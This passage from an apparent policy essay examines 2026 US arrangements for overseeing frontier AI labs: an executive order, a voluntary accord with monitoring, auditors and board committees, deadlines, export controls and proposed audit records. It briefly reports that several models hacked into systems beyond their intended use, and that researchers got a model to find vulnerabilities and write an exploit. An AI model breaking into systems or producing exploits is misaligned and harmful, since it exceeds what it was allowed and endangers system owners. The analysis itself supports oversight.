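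So far, cooperation between AI developers and the government has mainly produced promises rather than the binding rules that supporters of close ties might expect. In June 2026, Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and cybersecurity. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) says the order set up classified benchmarks run by the National Security Agency and a period for the government to examine models before release. Developers take part voluntarily. The order also expressly rules out any power to license AI models or require approval for them, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*.

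The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Trump signed it with the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI business. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

- controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use
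- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes the problems

The companies also promised to keep their models from hacking into systems or entering them in unintended ways, which several models had recently done. The accord created no legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding". It says that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense.

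At first the accord had no deadlines. On 3 December the White House announced that each company would form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and publish a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Each should have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. The companies "will aim" to hold a board committee meeting by the same date, according to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

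A company could therefore meet every deadline before an auditor has found any flaws. The deadlines are still useful, because outsiders can easily tell whether a company has hired an auditor, and breaking a promise to the president would be embarrassing. They would be more useful if companies had to publish the auditor's findings, or if a bad report had consequences.

The task force that negotiated the dates may have a conflict of interest of its own. One of its vice-chairs, the Pentagon's Emil Michael, knows a great deal about how the military uses AI, but he is helping to supervise the safety promises of companies whose newest models his department wants quickly. The task force began a 120-day term on 15 October and commissioned a report on three areas of risk, including "model control and accountability" (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). It has until mid-February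 2027 to recommend something stronger.

Some developers and their staff have asked for much more. On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to create tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Amodei, who opposes a general pause, called for a slowdown in September and then proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). The legislation would include a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a much stronger model to help build the next one.

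| | June executive order | September accord | Amodei's November plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main checks | Classified benchmarks and early government access | Internal team, outside auditor and board committee | Risk assessments, outside tests and evaluators inside developers |
| Required by law | No | No | Yes |
| Government could stop a model | No | No | Yes, by blocking risky training |

The administration has shown little interest in going that far. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice-president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. Amodei called the accord "a start", while White House adviser David Sacks said it showed companies "accepting responsibility". Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) reported that Sacks later dismissed the November plan as "regulatory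 capture", in which an industry shapes rules to suit itself.

His criticism deserves an answer, since a large developer can afford evaluators and legal delays more easily than a small one. But it also applies to the accord, because the six signatories promised to meet regularly and set standards for their own industry. Congress could reduce the danger in either case by writing the rules itself and applying them only to models above a certain level of ability.

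The June export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 show that the government can force a developer to act. The government imposed them three days after Anthropic released the models on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. The order barred only foreign nationals from using the models, but Anthropic could not check its users' nationality quickly enough, so it suspended access for everyone.

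Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company then trained a classifier that blocks the technique more than 99 per cent of the time. CAISI tested the new safeguards, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June. The episode shows that binding action can produce a fix within three weeks, but it is less clear that the fix was worth the disruption. Anthropic found that weaker models, including its competitors', could identify the same vulnerabilities, and the new classifier blocks more harmless programming requests. The company had an interest in playing down the flaw, but the government has not published the standard it applied, so outsiders cannot judge who was right.

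A developer does not need to sell models to the military to benefit from government testing. CAISI tested Anthropic's safeguards while the Pentagon was still trying to exclude the company as a security risk. The government also used its strongest powers on a company that was out of favour, so there is little reason to think that binding oversight comes from being a trusted supplier. However, one case cannot show that the government would have treated a trusted supplier more gently.

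Both companies say they want something more predictable. Anthropic wants "strong regulation" that applies equally to all frontier developers. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* argues that the federal government has advantages no private company can copy, such as classified intelligence and expertise in weapons of mass destruction. That is a good argument for legally binding government testing, whether or not the armed forces are a customer.

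### Records that would settle the question

CAISI and UK AISI could publish how many serious flaws they have found at each developer, how long each took to fix and how many remain, without revealing the technical details. They could also repeat old attacks on each new model to find out whether the fixes last. If developers fixed nearly all the flaws and the same kinds of attack stopped working, the case for government testing would be very strong. If many reports led to no fix, that would be a reason to make fixes compulsory.

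An independent laboratory with security clearances could run the same test on the public and military versions of a model. It would need to count refusals of lawful requests, obedience to unlawful ones and factual errors separately. If the military version refused fewer lawful requests but obeyed no more unlawful ones and made no more factual errors, that would be evidence against the claim that defence work weakens safety. The final text of OpenAI's contract could not replace such a test, because it would show what the company agreed to build and not how the model behaves.

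The Pentagon could resolve much of the dispute about Minab by giving congressional investigators the records of that strike. The investigators would need to know which model and software versions were used, how old the data was, what the system recommended and what warnings officers received. They should also examine a random sample of other strikes planned with Maven, because one case cannot show how often such mistakes happen. Comparing that sample with similar strikes planned without AI would show whether Maven made errors more or less common.

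The first auditors under the accord will also provide evidence, though how much depends on what they are allowed to examine. An auditor who sees only public models could miss the versions with the fewest safeguards. The most informative audit would include classified versions, compare the developer's forecasts with what later went wrong, and report to a body that neither builds nor buys the models.
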